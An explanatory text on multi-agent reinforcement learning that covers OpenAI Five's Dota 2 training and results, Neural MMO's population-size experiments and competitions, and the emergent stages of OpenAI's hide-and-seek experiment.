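Most of the rewards went to a single hero, which creates a problem in a team game. A hero that collects every reward for itself has no reason to help a teammate. If the team shares everything, on the other hand, a hero gets the same reward whether it did something useful or stood in a corner, and learning which actions helped becomes very slow. OpenAI's compromise was a number called team spirit, τ. If hero i earns ρ_i by its own actions, it receives

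r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ·mean(ρ),

where the mean is over the five heroes. Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, so that the mean is 1:

| Team spirit τ | Hero that earned 5 | Each of the other four | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Team spirit changes how the reward is divided among the heroes, but not the total. In small-scale tests, the heroes learned fastest at the very start when they were completely selfish (a team spirit of 0), but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. In the main run, team spirit began at 0.3 and rose to 1, so the heroes could first learn to fight and collect gold for themselves, and later learn when to give these up for the team.

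OpenAI also had to decide how much a distant reward should count. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Berner and colleagues convert this into a time horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the length of one step, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 1 − 1/6300, the horizon is 0.133 × 6300, or about 840 seconds. At this setting, which OpenAI Five reached late in training, a reward loses half its value for every ten minutes or so of delay. In the experiments that introduced PPO, the longest half-life was half a second.

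Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, had expected such long horizons to require hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system sets subgoals for another, but OpenAI Five learned to play with ordinary PPO. Berner and colleagues also continued training an agent that had been trained with a three-minute horizon, this time using longer ones. Its play improved with longer horizons, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes.

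OpenAI also ran a small experiment in which the only reward depended on winning or losing. To the researchers' surprise, the agent learned to beat OpenAI's hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. On this scale, a random player scores 0, the hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254, and a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. The agent was weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game, close to when it received its only reward. So the detailed rewards weren't necessary for teamwork, though learning was much slower without them and nobody knows whether this agent would have reached professional level.

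### From losing to professionals to beating the champions

By the championship match, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. The total covers only updating the weights, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to running the games and computing the agents' actions. According to OpenAI, the self-play amounted to 45,000 years of Dota 2.

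OpenAI Five needed so much play partly because it learned little from each game. PPO allows several rounds of updates on the same data, but in Berner and colleagues' tests, using each piece of play two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Training on data only a few minutes old also slowed learning considerably. The system therefore collected play in 30-second pieces, used each about once on average, and then discarded it.

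OpenAI's description of the early training gives the order in which skills appeared. At first the heroes wandered about aimlessly. Within hours they were collecting gold and fighting over lanes, and within days they were moving around the map to help one another. Attacks by all five heroes together came later. The main results against strong players were:

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
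|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Chinese all-star team | 0 | 1 |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance | 10 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

The first loss in the table came after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for OpenAI Five. According to OpenAI (2018), the network's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% before play began. The losses to paiN Gaming and the Chinese team at the annual world championship were more informative. The Register (2018) described the agents as precise in battle and poor at strategic planning. OpenAI responded mainly by increasing training compute, using eight times as much in total, and it attributes the later victories to this.

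OG was not in its best form in April 2019. Irpan (2019) pointed to a ranking that placed the team about eleventh in the world, but did not think this mattered much, since OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams too. The pool of only 17 heroes is a more serious qualification. It was small enough for OpenAI to compute the network's estimated chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible pairings of hero line-ups, and a search could then choose the best hero at each turn of the selection. In the first game, OG's first choice raised the estimate from 53% to 65%. Irpan noted that this method would not work with the full set of heroes.

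After the match, OG's N0tail predicted that his team would win at least one of five more games, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. From April 18 to 21, OpenAI Five played anyone who wanted to face it in a public event called the Arena. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once.

In 3,140 of those wins, the human team left the game, sometimes right after the heroes were chosen. OpenAI counted these as wins because people usually leave when they are losing. Without them, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, still a 99.0% win rate.

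ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team achieved ten of the 42 human victories over OpenAI Five. The players avoided large fights and pushed forward in separate lanes. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could support an attack on the team's base, and used invisibility, which the agents handled badly, to damage buildings and escape. OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought the agents could learn to deal with invisibility, but regarded the scripts as a clear weakness that more training would not remove.

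GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* also quotes Brockman as saying that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, since most of the winning players were very highly ranked. But the Arena is weak evidence about how OpenAI Five might have fared against a trained adversary like the one that beat KataGo, because it lasted only four days and the opponents were human.

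### Surgery, and starting again

During the ten months of training, Dota 2's developer, Valve, repeatedly changed the game's rules, and OpenAI kept giving the agents new observations and actions. Such changes alter the shape of the network, which usually means training a new one from scratch. OpenAI instead developed a method it called surgery, which edits a trained network to fit the new game without losing skill.

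The simplest operation adds an input. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ from two observations, and OpenAI wants to add a third, such as the time until certain creeps appear. Surgery changes the formula to 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0x₃. The output is unchanged, so the agent plays just as well, and training can then change the zero to a more useful value. This method does not work for enlarging the LSTM's memory, because if all the new weights start at zero, the new units behave identically and training can never make them different. When OpenAI doubled the memory, it gave the new weights small random values, the largest that did not noticeably harm play.

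Adding new actions required more caution. OpenAI once transferred control of "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game in exchange for gold, from a script to the network. At first the network used it worse than the script had, and the agents began to adapt their whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. After that, OpenAI introduced new actions in a gradually increasing share of games. OpenAI also had to perform surgery on every archived opponent without damaging it, since a damaged opponent would have been useless to train against.

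Deciding which weights to keep took a lot of manual work in the early operations. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this by tracing which inputs interact with which weights before and after a change. When they added 12 observations per hero to the network that had played OG, their method kept 98.7% of the weights.

To assess the drawbacks of surgery, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights on the final version of the game and network. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about 20% of the original compute. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

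Surgery clearly saved time. Twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months, although OpenAI would presumably have made fewer changes if each one had taken that long. But the agent that went through surgery levelled off at a lower standard than one that started fresh, and Berner and colleagues do not know how to avoid this. The 20% figure does not mean that OpenAI could have saved the other 80%, because Rerun used a design that came out of the first run.

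Rerun also had a failure that did not occur in the original run. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. It was available from the start of Rerun, and the agents' skill declined once they began using it. Training recovered when OpenAI banned the item. In the original run, OpenAI had added the Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that an item that can suddenly change hands makes rewards too erratic for the value function to learn to predict. They did not test this explanation, but the failure shows that the order in which an agent encounters parts of a game can affect what it learns.

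### What emerged and what OpenAI built in

Early in training, OpenAI Five fought large battles as soon as possible instead of collecting resources. It either won within 20 minutes or fell behind and slowly lost. Later it learned to concentrate gold on its strongest heroes and to avoid fights when it was behind, as people do. The final version still differed from human players by moving heroes between lanes more often, attacking with badly injured heroes when the risk was worth taking, and spending items and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save.

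Nobody programmed this style, so it is emergent in the weak sense. But the description comes mostly from human players' impressions, and Berner and colleagues say that the detailed rewards probably influenced the style. The restrictions also influenced it. Until shortly before the 2018 world championship, each hero had its own invulnerable courier that kept bringing it healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) identifies these couriers as the origin of the agents' high-pressure style.

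A clearer example is creep blocking, in which a hero obstructs creeps to slow them down. OpenAI had given its one-against-one program a special reward for this. An employee later left a two-against-two version training without that reward while on holiday, and returned to find that it had learned to block creeps.

Self-play also produced habits that OpenAI did not want. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought anyone who approached. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold in the other two lanes. OpenAI then randomly assigned heroes to lanes in training games and subtracted 0.15 from their reward for every second they spent in the wrong one. In a later test, early training went about as well without these assignments, so the agents might have dropped the habit without them. The assignments also make it harder to tell how much of the heroes' later movement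 between lanes they discovered themselves.

Early agents were too weak to kill Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team, so they learned never to go near it and kept avoiding it after they had become strong enough. In self-play the opponents have the same habit, so neither side gets punished for it, even though Leibo and colleagues had hoped that changing opponents would push agents out of such habits. OpenAI randomised Roshan's health, sometimes to almost nothing, so that the agents would occasionally find it easy to kill.

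Randomisation was also important for playing against people. In early 2017, OpenAI's first one-against-one agent could beat other programs but not humans. It started beating humans after OpenAI varied the units' health, speed and other properties in training. OpenAI Five's training also varied the heroes on each team and the items they bought.

OpenAI Five's most surprising skill was cooperating with human teammates, since it had trained only alongside copies of itself. OpenAI had assumed that this would need separate training. The evidence is again mostly the impressions of testers, who reported feeling supported by the agents.

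### Did it plan?

OpenAI Five's network had no component for making plans. It chose each action from its current observations and its memory, and training adjusted it on sequences only two seconds long. Yet its heroes seemed to organise attacks well in advance. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans in the network's memory.

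OpenAI researchers trained small additional networks, called decoders, to use the LSTM's memory to predict future events, such as whether a hero would help destroy a particular tower. The outcome often came after the end of the 34-second piece of play available for training. In that case, the decoder was trained to match its own discounted prediction from the end of the piece, which is also how a value function learns about later rewards. Training most of the decoders did not change the agent's weights, so it could not have put the information those decoders found into the memory.

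The decoders could often predict attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they predicted them earlier when reading the memories of better-trained agents. In the first game against OG, they predicted that OpenAI Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later it was about to do so. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but stopped predicting it when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

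Raiman and colleagues take this as evidence of planning. The memory contained information about the future, but that could be a forecast rather than a plan. A spectator who knows the game well can also predict which tower will fall next. The decoders also predicted which of OpenAI Five's own buildings the enemy would destroy, and OpenAI Five did not plan those attacks. A stronger test would be to change the part of the memory that seems to encode a target and see whether the heroes attack a different tower.

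## Neural MMO: what changes when the population grows

Neural MMO, which Joseph Suarez developed as an intern at OpenAI, put up to 128 learning agents in one world and made them compete for food. By comparison, a game of Dota 2 has ten heroes, and OpenAI's wrestling matches had two contestants. Neural MMO is named after massively multiplayer online games (MMOs), in which hundreds or thousands of people share a world that keeps running when any of them leaves.

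*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du et al., 2019) argued that the games in which learning agents had done best were too small. Go, Dota 2 and Capture the Flag have between 2 and 12 players, and a round ends within about an hour, whereas life on Earth has no fixed number of competitors and never restarts. Other researchers had simulated up to a million agents, but in very simple worlds. The paper presented massively multiplayer online games (MMOs) as a workable compromise, because people keep learning in them for hundreds of hours and they still take little computing power to simulate.

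### A world short of food

The world is a grid of tiles. At each time step, or tick, an agent can move one tile and make one attack. New agents enter at the edge, one per tick, until the population reaches a cap. When an agent dies, another can take its place, and the simulation continues.

Each agent starts with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health. It uses one unit of food and one of water per tick, and loses health when either runs out, so an agent that never eats or drinks dies after about 37 ticks. Water is unlimited. Stepping onto a forest tile gives five units of food and empties the tile, which then has a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each tick. Regrowth takes 40 ticks on average, and an agent uses 40 units of food in that time, so each agent needs at least eight forest tiles to survive indefinitely. An agent on its own can find these easily, but a hundred agents have to spread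 out to find enough.

Agents can also attack one another, and each point of damage transfers a unit of food and a unit of water from the victim to the attacker. The close-range attack kills a healthy agent in one blow, while the longest-range attack does little damage but freezes its target for two ticks.

An agent receives a reward of 1 for every tick it stays alive. It gets no separate reward for food, exploration or fighting, whereas OpenAI Five was rewarded separately for gold, towers and much else. The value function estimates how much longer the agent will live, with distant ticks counting for less. The designers still had some influence on what the agents learned. They adjusted the rules several times and deliberately made the close-range attack too strong, to check that agents would learn to use it.

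### Merging the servers

Lifetimes from separate experiments can't be used directly to compare agents from small and large populations, because survival also depends on the competition. An agent with 15 incompetent neighbours has plenty to eat, while an equally good agent among 127 skilled foragers may starve.

To compare agents trained in populations of different sizes, Suarez and colleagues borrowed a method from games companies, which sometimes merge two servers and put all the players into one world. They trained agents with population caps of 16, 32, 64 and 128, then placed the agents from two experiments together and compared their lifetimes. The agents from the larger population consistently lived longer.

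This result has more than one possible explanation. To save computing power, up to 16 agents shared a set of network weights, so the four experiments had one, two, four and eight separately trained groups. The agents in the largest experiment therefore had more varied opponents as well as more of them. They had also trained in worlds with up to 128 agents, while those in the smallest had never met more than 15 others. On the other hand, each update used a fixed amount of experience, divided among the groups, which put the larger experiments at a disadvantage. The agents from small populations were also fragile even when the number of competitors was similar to what they had trained with.

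The team then varied the number of agents and the number of groups separately, on a fixed map. Larger populations explored more of the map. This effect was much weaker when the maps varied, because populations of every size then explored well. Wider exploration is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the larger populations won the merged games.

Increasing the number of groups produced separate territories. A single group tended to follow one path deep into the map, while eight groups took many shallower paths and mostly kept to their own regions. An agent cannot outcompete copies of itself, so each group does best in an area that can feed all its members. The effect had a limit. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports that 32 groups saturated the available exploration strategies.

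Suarez and colleagues call these territories niches, and suggest that each group had to find a single advantageous skill or trick. Their evidence consists of maps of where the groups went, which doesn't establish this, because two groups can live in different places and behave identically. The maps also became less clear when combat gave agents a reason to approach one another.

The agents responded to their neighbours. The team took an agent's value function and calculated, for each nearby tile, how its estimate would change if another agent stood there. OpenAI's *Neural MMO* announcement reports that agents learned within a few minutes of training to keep their distance from each other, and that researchers at DeepMind had independently observed similar effects of competition.

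### From 4 agents to 256

Suarez took the project to MIT and repeated the experiment with a wider range of population sizes. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, trained agents for one day at each of three caps, without combat:

| Population cap in training | Average lifetime, in ticks | Average distance from starting point, in tiles |
|---|---|---|
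| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

Each eightfold increase in the cap lengthened the agents' lives by about 60%. Agents that had trained in groups of four could live off the food near where they entered, so they never learned to go further. When the researchers raised the cap for testing, these agents crowded together and starved. The test therefore measured how well agents coped with a crowd, which only those from the larger populations had practised. Agents from larger populations may also have had more experience to learn from, because the researchers measured training batches in steps of the whole world, and a step with 256 agents contains up to 64 times as much experience as a step with four.

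The same paper compares a learned forager with a simple hand-written program, which did much better. The program uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to search for the best route to food and water, and ignores what other agents are doing. On large maps, 1,024 tiles across with up to 1,024 agents, it survived for 3,224 ticks on average and travelled 137 tiles from its starting point. The learned forager, despite having competed with up to a thousand others, survived for 356 ticks and travelled 10 tiles. Each was tested only with copies of itself and neither could fight, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

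Agents that could fight did even worse when trained on the large maps. They lived for 57 ticks on average, while agents trained on small maps with at most 256 others lived for 73 when moved to the large ones. So the larger population did not produce the better agents this time. Training on large maps was unstable, and the policies eventually got worse. The large maps were also less crowded, with 1,024 tiles per agent at full capacity compared with 64 on the small maps. If pressure from neighbours drives learning, crowding may matter more than the total number of agents.

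Although the foraging program lived long among peaceful copies of itself, it had a rating of only 900 in tournaments against mixed opponents, below the learned fighter's 1,150 and a hand-written fighter's 1,500. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 95% of the time. The researchers later raised the learned fighter's rating to 1,600 by making training more stable.

### Does competition supply the curriculum?

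Suarez and colleagues concluded in 2019 that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". They meant that other agents increase the pressure to master whatever an environment offers, but can't make up for an environment that offers little. They point out that jungles produce more kinds of life than deserts. This view is less optimistic than that of the DeepMind manifesto, which gives the example of a dull solitaire game that becomes Go when a second player is added.

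The 2021 experiments mostly support them. When foraging was the only thing to do, agents in a population 64 times larger walked further and foraged better, but they did not develop a new kind of behaviour. Another experiment added combat, equipment and computer-controlled characters, with a penalty for dying as the only reward. The agents first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another, and finally to attack characters that dropped armour and did not fight back. Nobody had rewarded this sequence, so it is emergent in the weak sense, but each stage used something the designers had put into the game. Agents also died sooner on average once they learned to fight, because they had become more dangerous to one another.

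Go is not really a counterexample, because its rules for capturing stones were always there and only needed an opponent to take effect. But if such rules count as something the environment offered, the magnifier claim becomes very hard to refute, because the rules must allow whatever agents learn to do.

To tell whether adding agents or adding rules makes more difference, an experiment would have to vary both, for example by training 4 agents and 256 agents, each with and without combat. The 2019 paper came closest. All its populations trained with combat beat all those trained only to forage, but the test allowed combat, which the foragers had never practised. The 2021 paper compared population caps of 4, 32 and 256 with combat switched off. It also reported broadly similar learning at caps of 256 and 1,024 with combat on, but the larger population had a much larger map.

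### Richer rules, same population

The later public competitions provide part of the missing comparison, because the organisers kept making the game richer while the population stayed at 128. In the first of two held in 2022, each entrant controlled one of 16 teams of eight agents. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 1,600 entries. Hand-written programs were better at first, but learned policies overtook them, sooner when the opponents were stronger. Some entries did well against the organisers' fixed opponents but fell behind against other entrants, much as the simulated wrestlers had become too used to particular opponents.

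The second competition, in which the main goal was to survive, added better equipment, a market for trade and a safe area that shrank over time. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) reports that only three entrants won all ten of their games against the organisers' trained agents, compared with nine in the earlier competition. Most entrants avoided fighting to protect the points they earned by surviving. The winner's agents instead grew strong by fighting, and the cautious teams could not resist them when fights became unavoidable late in the game. This strategy worked largely because the other teams were so cautious, which is the sort of opportunity an autocurriculum is supposed to create. But people designed the entries and chose their rewards, so the adaptation came partly from them.

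Richer rules did not reliably produce richer behaviour either. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) reports that even the best entries failed to use all of the game's systems, and that team members specialised little. The paper suggests that survival was probably too broad a goal, so a few dominant strategies always won. Teamwork had been disappointing in 2021 too, when agents in teams of four learned only to split into pairs and fight other pairs, and even this required an extra reward for attacking.

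Version 2 therefore lets researchers give each agent a task, such as reaching a place or obtaining an item. This is a considerable retreat from the original idea, which was that a reward for staying alive would make it unnecessary to write tasks. The standard training set for the 2023 competition contained 1,297 tasks.

The 2023 entrants had eight hours to train their policies on one graphics processor, and the organisers tested the policies on 63 mostly difficult tasks. In *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) report that the best policy completed 25.2% of the tasks in a world shared with other entrants, while the organisers' baseline completed 6.4%. When copies of the best policy controlled all 128 agents, it completed only 17.1%, because the copies were stronger rivals than the other entries. The same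 dependence on rivals had led to the server merges in 2019.

Survival still mattered a great deal. Across 86 entries, the rankings by tasks completed and by lifespan correlated at 0.91. The two winning teams improved on the baseline mainly by ordinary engineering, such as training on more maps and adjusting the rewards. Both also removed the actions for giving away items and gold, which were of little use when each agent had its own task, so their agents could not learn to share these.

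### Much faster worlds

Version 2 could simulate about 3,000 agent steps per second on one processor core, which made large experiments slow. *Meta MMO* (Suárez, Sullivan and kywch, 2024) made training up to three times faster and trained one set of weights to play several smaller games. Suárez also founded PufferAI, which develops PufferLib, a free library for fast reinforcement learning.

*PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) presents a third version of Neural MMO, written in C, with hundreds to thousands of agents. It runs more than a million steps per second on one core. The largest training run took 80 hours on six consumer graphics cards and covered 640 billion steps, or roughly 12,000 years of play. That is about a quarter of OpenAI Five's playing time, though in a much simpler game. At version 2's speed, simulation alone would have taken a single core nearly seven years.

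Other simulators have followed. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving simulator that trains agents at 300,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor. By October 2026, PufferLib had reached version 5, and PufferAI had dropped support for older environments because they were at least 100 times slower.

PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* announcement reports training speeds of 500,000 to a million steps per second for Neural MMO. At the lower speed, a billion steps take about half an hour, compared with a few days in 2021. Limited computing power is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid varying the population and the rules in the same experiment.

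## Hide-and-seek: the game, the training and the six stages

Neural MMO had many agents but gave them little to do except eat and fight. Later in 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI put at most six agents in a world full of movable objects to play hide-and-seek. The two teams kept finding new ways to counter each other's strategies using boxes and ramps, although they were never directly rewarded for using them. This is probably the best-known example of an autocurriculum.

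### The rules

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. They play in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that they can move. The walls and rooms are fixed during a game but change between games. Some boxes are long enough to make good walls, and all are too high to climb without a ramp.

The agents are ball-shaped. They can move, turn, grab the nearest object and drag it, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so if the hiders lock a ramp, the seekers can't move it for the rest of the game.

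A game lasts 240 steps. In the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. In each of the remaining 144, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise. Each seeker receives the opposite. If all the hiders are out of sight for 100 of the scored steps and at least one is visible in the other 44, each hider ends with 100 − 44 = 56 points and each seeker with −56.

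The only other reward is a penalty for going too far outside the play area. Baker told Synced, in *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019), that OpenAI added it after hiders tried to leave the arena.

This reward is much simpler than OpenAI Five's long list of rewards for gold, towers and experience. It could be simple partly because agents can play the game without first learning a basic skill. The simulated wrestlers needed an extra reward to learn to stand, but a hider that moves at random is sometimes in view and sometimes hidden, so the reward varies even in the first games and the algorithm can learn from it.

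The designers also helped by giving the hiders 96 free steps, useful mainly for rearranging the arena, and by supplying ramps, useful mainly for climbing. Learning also depended on some smaller choices. Baker and colleagues report that it could take far more play if they changed the minimum number of long boxes, or if each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team.

### How the agents trained

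The agents trained by self-play with PPO, on the same computing system as OpenAI Five. Hiders and seekers all used copies of one network with 1.6 million weights, about a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five. The network used attention, which a later section explains, to handle a changing number of objects. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent separate weights, all six stages still appeared, but the agents needed more games to reach them.

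Each agent acted independently, with its own memory. It received the positions and velocities of objects and other agents only if they were in front of it and nothing blocked its view. It also received readings from distance sensors around its body. A hider inside a closed fort therefore received very little information about what was happening outside.

The value function, however, received the whole state of the game during training, including everything behind walls, much like the centralised critic of Lowe and colleagues.

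The standard agents reached the fourth stage after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, which took 34 hours. According to Synced, reaching the final stage took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs. By comparison, OpenAI Five had trained for ten months.

The simulation has since become much faster. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, describe a new version of the environment that runs 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, 31.7 billion steps would take under five hours, not counting the time to train the network.

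### Six stages in 458 million games

The reward is a poor measure of what the agents have learned, because neither team's average changes if both improve equally. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. Seekers cannot move during preparation, so only hiders can have moved or locked objects in that phase.

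| Stage | Games played so far | New behaviour | Sign of it in the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders flee and seekers follow | Little purposeful movement |
| 2. Forts | 25 million | Hiders build shelters | Boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| 3. Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers climb into the shelters | Ramps moved after preparation |
| 4. Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders put the ramps out of reach | Ramps moved and locked during preparation |
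| 5. Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | Boxes moved after preparation |
| 6. Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes first | More boxes locked during preparation |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), and the others come from Baker and colleagues. The figures are approximate. For example, adding up the rounded figures puts ramp defence at 110 million games, but the more exact measurement was 132.3 million.

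At first the agents learned only to run away and to chase. Once the seekers could chase well, running was a bad way to hide, because a seeker close behind a hider usually has it in view. The hiders then learned to build shelters that could protect them for the rest of the game. They pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them, so that the seekers could not see in or pull the boxes away. This took some learning because the hiders had to build the shelter before either team scored any points.

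The forts made ramps valuable to the seekers. A seeker had little reason to climb anything while the hiders were out in the open, but outside a sealed fort it lost a point at almost every step. After another 75 million games, the seekers were dragging ramps to the forts, climbing them and jumping in.

The hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area during preparation and lock them there before building. Previously this would have wasted their time, but now it protected them. Learning this took only about 10 million more games, probably because the hiders could already grab, drag and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps.

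The seekers then took 270 million games, well over twice as many as all the earlier stages together, to get past the hiders' ramp defence. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort. This became worth learning once the hiders locked the ramps, because free ramps had given seekers an easier way over the walls. The discovery may have taken so long because a seeker gains nothing from carrying out only the first part of the plan, though Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

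Box surfing is possible because the simulation lets an agent move by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent holds on to the box beneath it as it moves, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate could not move it this way, because they would have nothing outside the crate to push against. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the whole experiment as agents breaking a simulator, although the agents did not need to exploit the simulator in the first four stages.

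The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their fort. But their average reward kept falling even after they learned this defence, probably because a team of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Anyone watching only the reward would have missed this last stage or mistaken it for a decline.

Neither team received a bonus for trying new things with objects, so the sequence is a good example of what Leibo and colleagues call exploration by exploitation.

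### What the progression depended on

The sequence required, among other things, a large batch, which is the amount of play used for each update of the weights. The standard batch contained 64,000 pieces of play, each ten steps long. Halving it to 32,000 barely changed the number of games needed to reach stage 4, though training took longer in real time. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached stage 4.

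A likely reason is noise. Each update is an average over the batch, so its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. A batch of 8,000 is an eighth of the standard size, so its updates are about √8, or 2.8, times as noisy. If only a few games in a batch include a useful climb up a ramp, their effect can easily disappear in that noise. However, according to OpenAI's summary, the small batches failed "in the allotted number of episodes", so they might have succeeded with more training.

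The value function also needed full information about the environment. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent itself could observe, the progression stopped at stage 3, with seekers using ramps and hiders unable to prevent it. This is probably because a hider locks a ramp at the edge of the arena and then shuts itself in a fort from which it cannot see the ramp. A limited value function has to estimate the hider's future reward without observing the ramp. With full information, the estimate can reflect that the ramp is locked and the hider is safe, so training can credit the hider for locking it.

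The third requirement was variety in the games. In standard training, the number of agents, the objects, the walls and the starting positions all changed randomly. With less randomisation, fewer stages appeared, and the agents sometimes settled for cruder strategies. In some of these experiments, hiders ran away while carrying a box as a movable shield. This works fairly well, but the seekers never have a fort to climb into, so the later stages don't develop.

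Random starts may also help by occasionally putting agents in situations where a difficult skill is easy to find. OpenAI did this deliberately in Dota 2 by randomising the health of the monster Roshan. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) supports this explanation with a training method that starts many games in the middle, from positions where the value estimates are uncertain or changing quickly. The method mostly chose positions with the hiders already inside a room when the agents were learning to build forts, and positions with the seeker near a wall when they were learning to use ramps. The agents reached the last stage with half as much play as ordinary self-play needed.

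That experiment used a smaller version of hide-and-seek, with one room, one box, one ramp, two hiders and one seeker. It had only four stages, ending with ramp defence, by which point the agents had reached a Nash equilibrium. Box surfing was never likely, because the hiders need the only box to block the door. The smaller game ran out of new strategies because the players had found the best ones, as in the solitaire version of Go. The number of stages an autocurriculum produces evidently depends on what is in the world as well as on competition, which fits Suarez's view of competition as a magnifier.

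In *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), doubling the size of the playground did not add a stage, but the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence on the same hardware. They had to find the boxes and ramps in a larger space, with no extra time to prepare.

### Which stages were a surprise

Quanta Magazine reports that the first four stages did not surprise the team. The researchers had put ramps and locks into the game and could imagine what they were for.

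By contrast, Baker told Inverse that the team was "probably the most surprised" by box surfing, and OpenAI writes that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Surf defence was unexpected only because box surfing was. Anyone who had watched the hiders lock the ramps could have guessed that they would respond to box surfing by locking the boxes. Box surfing is therefore the one clear case of emergence in the strong sense, and it relied on a property of the simulator that the designers had built in without noticing.

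Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that the result was nice to know about but hardly surprising after Dota and StarCraft, and that the methods were not groundbreaking. His criticism of the methods is fair, since PPO, self-play and a value function with access to the full game state were already in use. But the hiders learned to use boxes without being rewarded for touching them, whereas OpenAI Five had been rewarded for much of what it learned to do.

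The long wait before box surfing also shows how hard it is to tell when an autocurriculum has finished. If OpenAI had stopped at 300 million games, after nearly 200 million without a new strategy, it would have reported four stages and a stable ending. Likewise, the experiment can't show that surf defence is the last stage. A seventh might appear if training ran for another billion games, or there might not be one.

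### What three runs can show

Baker and colleagues plot three training runs, each started from different random numbers, so the sequence is unlikely to be a fluke of one starting point. But three runs are too few to estimate reliability well. If each run had only a 37% chance of going through all six stages, all three would still do so about one time in 20. Three runs also give little information about how long box surfing usually takes to appear, since a rare discovery could easily come much earlier or later in a fourth.

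All three runs used the same rules and training method, so neither they nor more runs of the same kind can show whether other methods would find the same strategies. The count of six stages is also partly a matter of judgement, because people watched the games and decided what counted as a new stage. Someone else might regard box surfing as an advanced form of ramp use.

Mei and colleagues partially replicated the experiment. They built their own training system, used the same network and settings as OpenAI, and found the first four stages in the same order, reaching the fourth up to five times faster. This shows that the early stages did not depend on OpenAI's private software, although the check was not fully independent because Yi Wu worked on both projects. Mei and colleagues do not report whether their agents went on to surf boxes, so the original experiment is still the best evidence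 for the last two stages.

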